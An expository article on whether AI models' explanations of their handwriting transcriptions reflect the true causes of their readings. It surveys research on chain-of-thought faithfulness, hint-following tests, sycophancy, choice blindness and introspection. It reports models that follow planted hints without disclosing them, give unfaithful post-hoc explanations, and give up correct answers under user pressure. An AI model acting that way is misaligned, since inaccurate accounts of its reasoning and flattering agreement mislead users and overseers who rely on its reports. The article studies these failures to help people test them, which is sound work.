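The answer about the descender would misreport the cause in the worked example, because the strokes there favoured "Hoskins". An accurate explanation would be that the model chose the more familiar surname even though the stroke looked more like this writer's long "s", and that the odds were close. The same answer, word for word, might have been true on a page where the strokes favoured "Hopkins".

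The image is still in the sequence when the model writes its explanation, so the model can attend again to the patches that show the third letter. It can then describe the stroke, whether or not that stroke played any part in the reading. The description can be useful and might lead the model to withdraw "Hopkins". But it isn't independent of the first reading, because the name is now in the text and makes a description that fits it more likely. Something like this may have happened with the Carroll letter, where Gemini explained why the writer had crossed out a word. He hadn't crossed it out, so the explanation fits Gemini's own markup better than it fits the page.

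A model can write a generic justification without using the image. The letter "p" has a descender in almost any handwriting, so the model could write the sentence from the spelling of "Hopkins" alone. Image gain, which Karamolegkou and colleagues calculated for transcribed words, could in principle help detect this. A gain near zero for the word "descender" would suggest a stock phrase. A high gain would show that the model used the image to write the explanation, but not whether it used the image to transcribe the word.

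A single answer can mix all of these, and its wording doesn't show which part is which. Only a report of the cause would help a historian find the other names at risk.

### Carrying the one

In March 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of a model's explanation with its internal workings. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. One pathway approximates the sum, and another works out the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens.

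The explanation is good arithmetic, and anyone can use it to check that the answer is 95, but this model reached the answer in a different way. Anthropic suggested that the model had learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing them. If the same applies to handwriting, a model could have learned to talk about descenders from paleographers while recognizing letters in a quite different way. Nobody could tell this from the transcription, just as nobody could tell from the number 95 how the model did the sum.

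Research on other models also suggests that they don't use the school method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices using a "Clock" algorithm, which is somewhat like adding hours by turning the hand of a clock.

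Establishing such things takes experiments on the network itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the usual procedure with a simpler example. Researchers at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that internal features for "Texas" became active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The changed answer is evidence that the features contributed to the output. Šekrst and Geld caution that the features belong to a substitute model that imitates the original, although the researchers observe the effect in the original's answers. The procedure also takes a lot of human effort for each prompt, so an archive could hardly use it on every doubtful name.

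The addition case shows that a model's explanation can give a correct method for the task but misdescribe how the model got its answer. Larger experiments are needed to measure how often this happens, because the case covers only one older model and one kind of problem, and the model answered without writing out any steps. A model that carried the one in its written reasoning before answering could truthfully say so afterwards, at least if that reasoning contributed to the answer.

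### Whether stored states give the model access to its reasons

Sarkar thinks that a model's explanation of its own output can't report what caused it. A real explanation would refer to the training data, the parameters or the activations (the network's internal values) involved in the output. If the model can't draw on this information when it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect it. Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations", statements that look like explanations of an output but are separate from the process that produced it. Sarkar thinks even "rationalisation" suggests too much reflection and prefers to describe them as samples from the space of texts "with the shape of justifications".

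Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who submitted a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were. That reply came from the same kind of process that had produced the cases, so it was not an independent check.

The weak point of the argument is its "if" clause. The model computes keys and values from its activations, and the tokens of an explanation can attend to them. The states at the token before "Hopkins" may well contain traces of both surnames and of how close the choice between them was. An explanation could use these traces, and in some experiments models can report certain internal states that researchers have planted. Sarkar's conclusion holds for the random draw and the output of the last layer, but whether a model uses the information in its intermediate layers is an empirical question.

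The addition case gives some reason for doubt. By the time the model described carrying the one, at least part of the work of both pathways should have been available in its keys and values, unless it all took place in the last layers, but the model didn't mention it. Evidently a model can have access to a state without describing it, and a ready-made answer from the training texts is much easier to produce.

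People also give explanations of this kind. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe a study in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour from general beliefs about what causes what, which is why an outsider tends to give the same explanation. They accepted that people have access to some of their own mental contents, such as what they are attending to or feeling.

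Šekrst and Geld draw a parallel between such findings and the words language models learn to produce alongside a process. For transcription, this suggests comparing the explanation from the model that wrote the text with one from another model given the page and the finished text. If both explain "Hopkins" in the same way, the explanation is no evidence of special access. It may still be true, since the obvious cause is sometimes the real one.

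"Because of the descender" implies that without the descender the model would probably have written something else. Even with complete access to the stored states, the model would have to work out how much the descender contributed, because those states come from a page that has it and contain no record of what the network would have done with a different page. A historian can test this more directly by erasing the descender from a copy of the image and transcribing the page again, several times if the model samples, since a single run could differ by chance.

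## Testing whether stated reasons match the causes of an output

Covering the descender on a copy of the image and transcribing it again is a simple version of the standard test of faithfulness. A researcher changes one factor in the input, then checks whether the output changes and whether the explanation named that factor. Researchers call the changed input a counterfactual, because it shows what the model would have done with a different page. Some researchers alter whatever the explanation cites. Others add their own cause to the input and check whether the explanation mentions it.

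### Covering the descender

In the surname example, if the historian paints over the trace below the line in the colour of the paper, the letter may look like a short "s", which is new evidence for "Hoskins". Covering the trace with a patch that resembles the existing damage removes evidence without adding any.

A patch that hides all the useful strokes leaves only the language prior, which favoured "Hopkins" by 10 to 1. The model then reads "Hopkins" in about 91 runs in 100, up from about 59. The explanation fails the test because the reading becomes more common without the stroke that supposedly supported it. If "Hopkins" had become much rarer, the test would have supported the explanation.

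The historian then restores the trace and changes the text around it. Suppose the letter clearly mentions a "Hopkins" near the top, and the historian changes that name to "Hoskins". If the doubtful name now comes out as "Hoskins" in most runs, the earlier mention was a cause, and an explanation that cited only the descender was incomplete. If a reading has two causes that are each enough on their own, removing either one changes nothing, so the historian has to remove both to see an effect.

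### Altering what an explanation cites

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, ran this kind of test on text. They asked a model whether a film review was positive or negative, and then which words it needed to decide. They replaced those words with "[REDACTED]" and asked the model to classify the review again, allowing "unknown" as an answer. If the model could still classify the review, the words weren't necessary and the explanation was unfaithful.

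The second classification took place in a new session, because the model may match its answer to the earlier exchange if that exchange is still in its context. The historian also needs to use a new session for this step.

The results varied by model, task and type of explanation. On film reviews, Llama 2's explanations were most faithful when it rewrote the review to reverse its own verdict, Mistral's when it listed the important words, and Falcon 40B's when it redacted those words. These models date from 2023, but if faithfulness varies this much between tasks, a good result on film reviews gives little reason to expect the same when models transcribe handwriting.

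The closest published test to the historian's uses photographs and is described in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ask a vision-language model to answer a question about a picture and then explain its answer. Another model picks out up to two visual features that the explanation cites. An image editor changes them one after the other, and software checks that each change stayed mostly within the intended area. The researchers then repeat the question with the edited picture. In one example, a model cited the strings of a racket as the reason for its answer. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

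A response passes if the new answer and the new explanation both fit the edited picture. The answer can stay the same if other visible features still support it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of six models, with an average score of 0.60 out of 1 on 300 questions. The others scored between 0.44 and 0.57. After a single edit, 71% of Gemini's answers fitted the new picture, but only 61% of its explanations did. An automated judge scored the responses, and it matched two human annotators in 83 of the 88 cases where they agreed with each other.

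A model may score low because it failed to notice the edit, rather than because its explanation misreported a cause. In a side experiment with 48 driving scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B counted a vehicle's axles correctly in 69.0% of the original pictures and 34.5% of the edited ones. A model that still cites a covered descender may have overlooked the patch in the same way. Even so, the historian would learn that the model's sentence about the descender doesn't describe a visible stroke. A pass is also weak evidence, because, as Ding and colleagues point out, it shows only that the edits they tried revealed no inconsistency, not that the explanation gives the internal cause.

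Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit models' explanations of their own outputs. Outputs vary between runs, so a change after an edit to the input may be due to chance. Models also react to trivial differences, such as a missing comma. They may ignore the input and rely on what they already know. For example, models have still named the sentiment of a text after researchers removed every word that expressed it. Edited inputs can also look so unnatural that a model refuses to answer, or contain patterns that it can exploit.

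These are good reasons for controls. The historian can repeat each run, and can also cover a flourish in the margin to see how much the reading changes after an edit that shouldn't matter. The point about ignoring the input partly supports the tests. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that if an explanation attributes an answer to certain words, and the answer stays the same without them, the explanation didn't give the true basis of the answer. The historian is testing whether this is true of the explanation that cites the descender. The objection seems stronger against benchmark scores built from single runs than against a careful test of one name.

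### Reasoning written before the answer

Unlike a later explanation, reasoning that a model writes before it answers can be a cause of the answer. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on language models for mobile networks, expresses this as

*p*(*t*, *y* | *x*) = *p*(*t* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *t*)

where *x* is the input, *t* the reasoning and *y* the answer. The model produces the reasoning from the input, and then the answer from the input and the reasoning together.

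In the same equation, the answer still depends directly on *x*, so something in the input can influence the answer without appearing in the written reasoning, *t*. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) points out that a hidden influence can also shape both the reasoning and the answer. For example, a model that already favours the familiar surname may look for a tail to justify it.

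Researchers have tested whether models' stated reasons match the causes of their answers by planting misleading cues in prompts. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues (2023) attributed an answer to an authority or arranged the answers to a prompt's examples in a pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

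Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer after a hint in the text. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They were least likely to acknowledge the hint when it told them they had given the hinted answer before (35.5%). They acknowledged a Stanford professor's opinion in 53.9% of cases and an answer hidden in the question's metadata in 69.9%.

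These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its 2025 figure. Young attributes the increase partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Judging the same 10,276 cases a different way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words that indicate a mention of the hint. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the answers did in only 28.6%. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young concludes that the models suppress what they have recognised. That goes further than the evidence, since an answer to a multiple-choice question can be short and nobody had asked the models how they reached it. But whatever the reason for the omission, a user who sees only an answer that leaves out the hint doesn't learn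 about it.

The post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on* reports a 2026 replication at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that tested 30 models, including Claude Fable 5. All of them followed wrong hints at least sometimes. Newer Claude models did so less often than older ones, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often and rarely mentioned the hints. The post disputes Anthropic's claim, made in the documentation for some newer Claude models, that tests like these no longer worked because the models had largely stopped following hints.

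The researchers could see only summaries of the newest models' reasoning, which may have left out mentions of a hint that were in the original. They also failed to reproduce the 2025 figures for DeepSeek-R1. Part of the difference may come from the model used as judge, since an older Claude model detected far less acknowledgement than a newer one in the same transcripts.

All 30 models acknowledged a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The median gap was 34 percentage points. It was still 19 points after the researchers excluded questions that a model sometimes got right without help, where the hint may not have caused the answer.

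An archive's catalogue entry can act as a hint too. If the user mentions that a letter comes from the "Hopkins family papers", the model may write "Hopkins" because of the entry and then cite the descender of the "p" as its reason. If handwriting follows the same pattern, the model would be less likely to mention the catalogue when the catalogue is right. The historian can check whether the entry affected the reading by having the model transcribe the page with and without it.

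Many influences on a transcription are in the image, and models seem to report these less often than influences in text. Balasubramanian and colleagues asked models which of two outlined objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. They planted cues in the text, such as asterisks around one answer, or in the picture, such as a thicker outline around one object. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, often mentioned the cues, but they mentioned the visual ones less. Other models mentioned almost none of the cues, even those that strongly affected their answers. The study used models from 2025 and earlier.

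In that study, a model sometimes reasoned correctly towards one answer and then abruptly gave the other. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest treating such reversals as a warning sign, since they can reveal an influence that the reasoning doesn't mention. Similarly, when transcribing Boole's letter, Gemini favoured "every evening" in its reasoning but then wrote "occasionally". A reader with access to the reasoning could look for such reversals and check those words first.

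### Explanations that help predict a model's answers

These tests are designed to find failures. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. In one of its tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will decide about a similar patient who differs in one or two respects. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.

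If *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ its accuracy with it, the measure is

normalized simulatability gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in prediction that the explanations provide. For example, if a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Perfect prediction with explanations would give 100%, and a negative value would mean that the explanations made prediction worse.

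Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. They took both cases in each pair from the same real dataset, which avoids some of the unnatural edits that Herrewijnen and colleagues criticise. Every model's explanations helped the predictor on average, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. The best models' explanations removed about a third of its errors.

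Almost any sensible explanation might help a predictor, so the team replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. This is close to the insider-outsider comparison that Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests. The table shows the average gain for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
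|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations were more useful than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. Access to hidden reasoning can't fully explain this advantage, because the Gemma 3 models had it too and they don't write hidden reasoning. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. This result is hard to reconcile with Sarkar's view that an explanation is separate from the process that produced the output.

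But the advantage of a model's own explanations is small, since explanations from other models provided between 88% and 95% of the gain. The rest may not require a model to observe how it reached a particular answer. The same network produces the decision and the explanation, so if it gives a lot of weight to chest pain, this may show up in both.

An explanation can predict a model's other outputs without naming the cause of a particular one. Suppose the model says it chose the more familiar surname because the letter was faint. This explanation could predict its readings of other faint names very well, even if a pen stroke had been the deciding factor in this case. It would still help a historian decide which other names to check.

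The gains are also averages, ranging from 42.8% on diabetes cases to 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Between about 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

Randomness explains only part of the shortfall. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, but the measured gain was 35.6%. All the main tests required a choice between two answers, and Mayne and colleagues say that extending the measure to free text is an open problem. The present method would therefore suit a choice between "Hopkins" and "Hoskins" but not a full transcription.

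### Larger models and longer explanations

In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 62 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and recorded whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the new word. An earlier version of this test counted only the inserted words that changed an answer, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the entire question as its explanation.

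To prevent this, Siegel and colleagues measured the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. The correlation is 1 if the explanations mention all the words that mattered and no others, and 0 if whether a word is mentioned is unrelated to whether it mattered. If a model mentions 60 of 100 words that changed its answer and 20 of 100 that didn't, the correlation is 0.41. If it writes longer explanations that mention 90 of the first group and 70 of the second, it includes more of the real causes, but the correlation falls to 0.25.

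Larger models scored higher, and within a model family they tended to mention more of the influential words and fewer irrelevant ones. Training a model to follow instructions had no clear effect of its own. Much of the apparent difference came from the length of the explanations, since longer ones mentioned more words of both kinds. Likewise, a long commentary on "Hopkins" that covers the descender, the sentence, the family and the writer's habits is more likely to include the real cause, but the reader still doesn't know which item it is.

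The benefit of size may not continue indefinitely. Mayne and colleagues found steady improvement with size in the Qwen 3 family but no clear trend among the commercial models, and Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and whether it acknowledged hints.

Siegel and colleagues also raise a more basic doubt about their result, which is that the explanations could be faithful by coincidence. If a problem has one natural solution, a competent model will use it, and an explanation learned from people will describe it. A model that says it read a clearly written "p" as a "p" "because of the descender" could be right for this reason. Faded names are a harder test because the letter's shape and the name's familiarity can each lead to the same reading.

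### Training for faithful explanations

The same kind of test can also be used to train models. *Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves. It proposes changing the factors described as decisive in a model's reasoning and rewarding the model if its behaviour changes accordingly.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried a related method on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They inserted a random word or a biased hint, such as a teacher's opinion, into each question. They then used reinforcement learning to reward explanations for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the model's answer, and for leaving it out if it hadn't. They balanced the two kinds of case so that a model gained nothing by always or never mentioning the insertion.

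Before training, the correlation between influence and mention was near zero. Afterwards it was 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen with random words, and up to 0.66 with biased hints. The models also improved on question sets they hadn't trained on. Their explanations became shorter, and they didn't achieve the higher scores by copying more of the question.

In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became much better at this, but when they explained their answers they still didn't mention the insertion, and often said the inserted word had no effect. A historian might therefore learn more by asking whether the catalogue entry affected the reading than by asking "why?", though these models could answer the first kind of question reliably only after special training.

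The gains from reinforcement learning may be partly an artefact. Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions mattered before training and didn't update the labels as the models changed. They acknowledge that the models' decisions may have shifted towards these labels, which would raise the score without better disclosure.

Training a model to disclose one kind of influence also did little to improve its disclosure of the other. Llama, trained only on random words, reached a correlation of 0.18 on biased hints. Qwen showed no such transfer, and neither model showed transfer from biased hints to random words. A model that has learned to mention a teacher's opinion in a quiz may therefore still leave out the catalogue entry that led it to write "Hopkins".

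## What happens when a user questions or misreports the model's answer

A model's answer to a follow-up message depends on the message's wording as well as on the handwriting. Suppose the model has written "Hopkins" and the user, misremembering, asks "why did you read Hoskins?" The model can correct the user, or it can defend "Hoskins", perhaps by citing the same stroke it would have cited for the "p". A user who remembers the transcription correctly might ask "are you sure?", which adds no information about the page, or might say that the name looks more like "Hoskins".

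### Choice blindness in people

People can fail to notice when someone misreports their choices to them, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then handed them the photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenters used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. People pointed out only 13% of these swaps at the time. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that some of them gave reasons that were true only of the rejected face, so those reasons can't explain the original choice.

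The term "choice blindness" may overstate what people fail to notice. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a computer and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after swaps even when participants didn't mention the swap. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often notice the swap without saying so. Similarly, when a model goes along with a misreport, that doesn't show it failed to detect the error, since its real answer is usually still in the conversation.

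### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment for 15 language models. Each model read 200 pairs of chatbot responses, picked the better one in each pair and gave its reasons. After a model had picked B, Wu replied, "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked what made A stronger. Nine models accepted the misreport in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

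In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 accepted one of 100 misreports. Its original reasons described Response A as "unhelpful and repetitive", but after the misreport it described the same response as "focused, clear, and relevant".

Wu also ran a version in which the models first gave only the letter of the option they chose, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted 51.7% of the misreports, up from 1.5%. But acceptance rose significantly in only four of the 15 models, and six still caught nearly all the misreports.

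Wu concludes that the models catch misreports by matching text and not by monitoring themselves. That seems right for the models that needed their earlier reasons to catch them, but rereading the conversation is also a good way for a model to find out what it wrote. A model that replies "I read Hopkins, not Hoskins" has checked the transcription correctly, though the reply doesn't show that it knows anything else about its choice. Researchers can test for such knowledge more directly by inserting words the model didn't write into its earlier answer.

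Wu's models judged typed text and date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models transcribing handwriting. A transcription usually gives no reasons, so it resembles the version without them. But it contains the name "Hopkins" itself, which contradicts the user more plainly than a letter does, though the model would have to find that name in a full page of text.

The models accepted misreports more often when their original preference was weak. Wu counted a preference as weak if it went against the human labellers' choice, which is only a rough sign of the model's own uncertainty. If the pattern holds for handwriting, models would be most likely to accept misreports about names whose readings are uncertain, which are the names users ask about.

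### Giving way to disagreement

In another condition, Wu reported the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across 13 models (Wu excluded two because of a coding error). Models that had corrected nearly every calm misreport gave up the same choices when the user disagreed. They could evidently find their earlier answer, so forgetting doesn't explain the change. Researchers call this tendency to go along with the user "sycophancy."

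Changing a judgment about which chatbot response is better isn't clearly a mistake, since people often disagree about this. A surname, however, has a right answer. The user may have good grounds for preferring "Hoskins", such as a parish register, but the model's agreement adds very little to those grounds if it would have agreed anyway.

Suppose a model changes its answer to agree with the user in 95 of 100 cases when the user is right and in 90 of 100 when the user is wrong. By Bayes' rule, its agreement multiplies the odds that the user is right by 95/90, or about 1.06, which raises a 50% chance to 51%. If the model keeps its answer, the odds are multiplied by 5/10, and the chance falls from 50% to 33%. These rates are invented, but they show why a very agreeable model's refusal to change its answer can be stronger evidence than its agreement.

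### Sticking with an answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, separated the effect of a model seeing its own earlier answer from the effect of disagreement. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on 2,000 questions that each offered two possible latitudes for a city. After Gemma answered, a second prompt either showed its answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also described another model's advice and how accurate that model was. The researchers invented this other model, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no advice.

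Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see the answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

In an easier task, choosing which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced Gemma's correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answers in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was evidently rechecking the question rather than simply copying the earlier answer. A model that sees its own "Hopkins" may likewise recheck the handwriting, though it would be biased towards that name.

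Disagreement had the opposite effect. When the other model disagreed, Gemma changed its answer in 39.2% of trials with the answer visible and in 85.0% with it hidden. Suppose a model is 80% confident in "Hopkins", and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says "Hoskins". Bayes' rule gives

odds of "Hopkins" to "Hoskins" = 4/1 × 3/7 = 12/7

The model's confidence should fall from 80% to 63%, and it should keep "Hopkins". With the answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify. If the model's confidence fell 2.6 times as far here, it would drop to about 37%, and the model would switch to "Hoskins". Advice that agreed with Gemma had almost exactly the right effect.

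Gemma gave weight even to advice that was no better than guessing. With its own answer hidden, it usually followed an adviser who was right 50% of the time on two-option questions if its confidence was below 77%. A user's "are you sure?" contains no more information than that advice, but Kumaran and colleagues didn't test the phrase, and the criticism in their study came from a supposed model, not a person.

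Gemma no longer favoured the visible answer when the prompt attributed that answer to a different model. It changed the answer about equally often whether the answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found a related effect in what models say about errors. They planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. Qwen2.5-72B explicitly identified the error in 16.7% of 30 problems, and in 70% when a copy of the false step also appeared in a block labelled as memory.

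A general warning that earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%. This suggests that, for a transcription, asking about the surname in line 4 is more useful than expressing general doubt. But Chen and colleagues selected problems on which the models had failed to correct the error unprompted. The models also often reached the right final answer without mentioning the false step, so the label mostly changed what they said about the error and had little effect on their accuracy.

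### Asking a model to correct its own transcription

Crosilla, Klic and Colavizza (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition*, tested self-correction on handwriting. They gave each of eight models from 2024 the page image and its own transcription, and asked for corrections in three rounds. The first round covered spelling, punctuation and missed words, the second covered layout, and the third was a final comparison with the image. The table gives the CER before and after correction for three of the models.

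| Handwriting | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern English | 1.75% → 1.39% | 1.75% → 8.55% | 2.30% → 5.06% |
| Modern French | 1.69% → 1.74% | 1.63% → 1.61% | 6.47% → 10.23% |
| 18th-century Italian | 33.53% → 36.56% | 20.55% → 20.08% | 28.76% → 31.11% |
| 19th-century Italian | 36.34% → 36.25% | 26.43% → 26.00% | 37.07% → 40.08% |

GPT-4o and Claude made small gains on some collections and lost accuracy on others, while Qwen got worse on all four. Crosilla and colleagues conclude that the models have no consistent or significant ability to correct themselves. The instructions may be part of the problem, since each round invites changes and a request to correct "any spelling errors" could lead a model to correct the writer's spelling instead of its own misreadings.

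These models are now more than two years old, and no one appears to have published a retest of self-correction on handwriting with 2026 models. Current models read far better, so they have fewer errors to correct and might also be better at finding them. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) still describes it as an open question whether language models can reliably correct machine transcriptions of historical documents without damaging or inventing text.

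The closest recent evidence is the Urdu study by Yaqoob and colleagues. A draft from the printed-Urdu recogniser helped Gemini and Claude, but much poorer drafts from Tesseract helped them far less. Across the four models tested, the Tesseract drafts lowered error rates by only 0.7% to 7.4% relative to using the image alone. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the draft's quality. A second program can supply letters the model missed, but the model's own transcription contains only what it has already read.

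The weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B made the better draft slightly worse on average, worsening 41.7% of the draft's lines and improving 40.4%. The prompt told the models that the text was often wrong, and Yaqoob and colleagues think this may have encouraged too many changes.

### What a change, a defence or an apology is worth

If the model changes "Hopkins" to "Hoskins" after the user asks "are you sure?", the user has some reason to think the name was doubtful, since Gemma changed its answers more often when its initial confidence was low. But the change is poor evidence that "Hoskins" is right. If the model defends "Hopkins" instead, its defence isn't an independent second reading. If the user misreports the answer as "Hoskins" and the model defends that name by citing the same stroke it cited for "Hopkins", its explanation of "Hopkins" deserves less weight too, because the model can evidently use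 that stroke to justify either name.

A model that learns of its mistake may also explain frankly what went wrong. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short exam answers to the ages and genders of their writers. Lee then told the models the correct matches and asked them to explain their original choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model. Yet in the basic version of the task, it had the lowest accuracy (23%) and the highest average confidence (88%).

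The study used only three texts and measured self-criticism crudely, by counting one word. Each conversation was separate, so the results don't show whether admitting a mistake would have improved the model's later answers in the same conversation. Still, if a model replies that the more familiar surname misled it, that isn't a reason to expect its next reading to be better.

### Asking again without suggesting an answer

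These findings suggest asking again in a new conversation, with the image but without the earlier transcription. Neither the model's earlier answer nor the user's disagreement can then influence the new answer. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated under these conditions.

The request shouldn't mention either name or imply a mistake. The user could ask the model to describe the strokes of the third letter in the surname on line 4, then give every reading they allow, and only then choose one or say that it can't tell. That way, the model describes the strokes before it has a name to justify. An image of the whole page lets the model compare the letter with others by the same writer, but it also shows any earlier "Hopkins", so it may be worth trying an image of the line alone too.

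The user can also ask for an exact copy. Lee and colleagues at Amazon tried adding a warning that the page might contain typos and an instruction not to correct any words. In two small models, this reduced the extra errors from altered words by roughly 30% to 50%. It also made the models slightly less accurate on unaltered pages, where Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate rose from 0.29% to 0.66%.

When the user needs the model to consider a particular reading, it is better to write "an earlier transcription has Hopkins", which is true and doesn't present the name as the model's own answer or the user's opinion. The user can run the same request in another new conversation with "another possible reading is Hoskins". If the model endorses whichever name it is given, its answers don't help to decide between them. The same name both times is better evidence, although a strong language prior could still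 produce the same mistake twice.

Nobody seems to have tested this procedure on handwriting. Repeating the transcription independently several times would show how stable the reading is. If the user has found the man in a parish register, the model can help compare the entry with the letter, but the user should judge the register's evidence separately from the model's agreement.

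## What models can detect and report about their internal states

A model that tells a user "I read Hopkins, not Hoskins" may only have reread the transcription. Researchers who test for introspection require that the report be accurate and that an internal state of the network cause it. Conversation alone can't establish this, because models have learned from their training texts how people talk about their own thoughts. Some researchers therefore change a model's internal states directly and check whether its reports change too.

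### Four criteria, applied to the descender

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for a model's description of its own internal state: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. The explanation that the third letter has the descender of a "p" can be judged by all four.

Accuracy is the simplest. In the worked example the explanation fails, because the strokes favoured "Hoskins".

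A description is grounded if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. If a model calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to, the description is accurate but ungrounded. The descender explanation would be ungrounded if the model would have cited a descender regardless of how the network had represented the stroke.

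Internality requires the causal route to run inside the network, not through text the model has already written. A generic justification based on the spelling of "Hopkins" would fail this test. Lindsey's wording excludes only inferences from the model's outputs, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) also requires that nobody could work out the report from the input. A description based on a fresh look at the stroke would fail this stricter test, however good it was.

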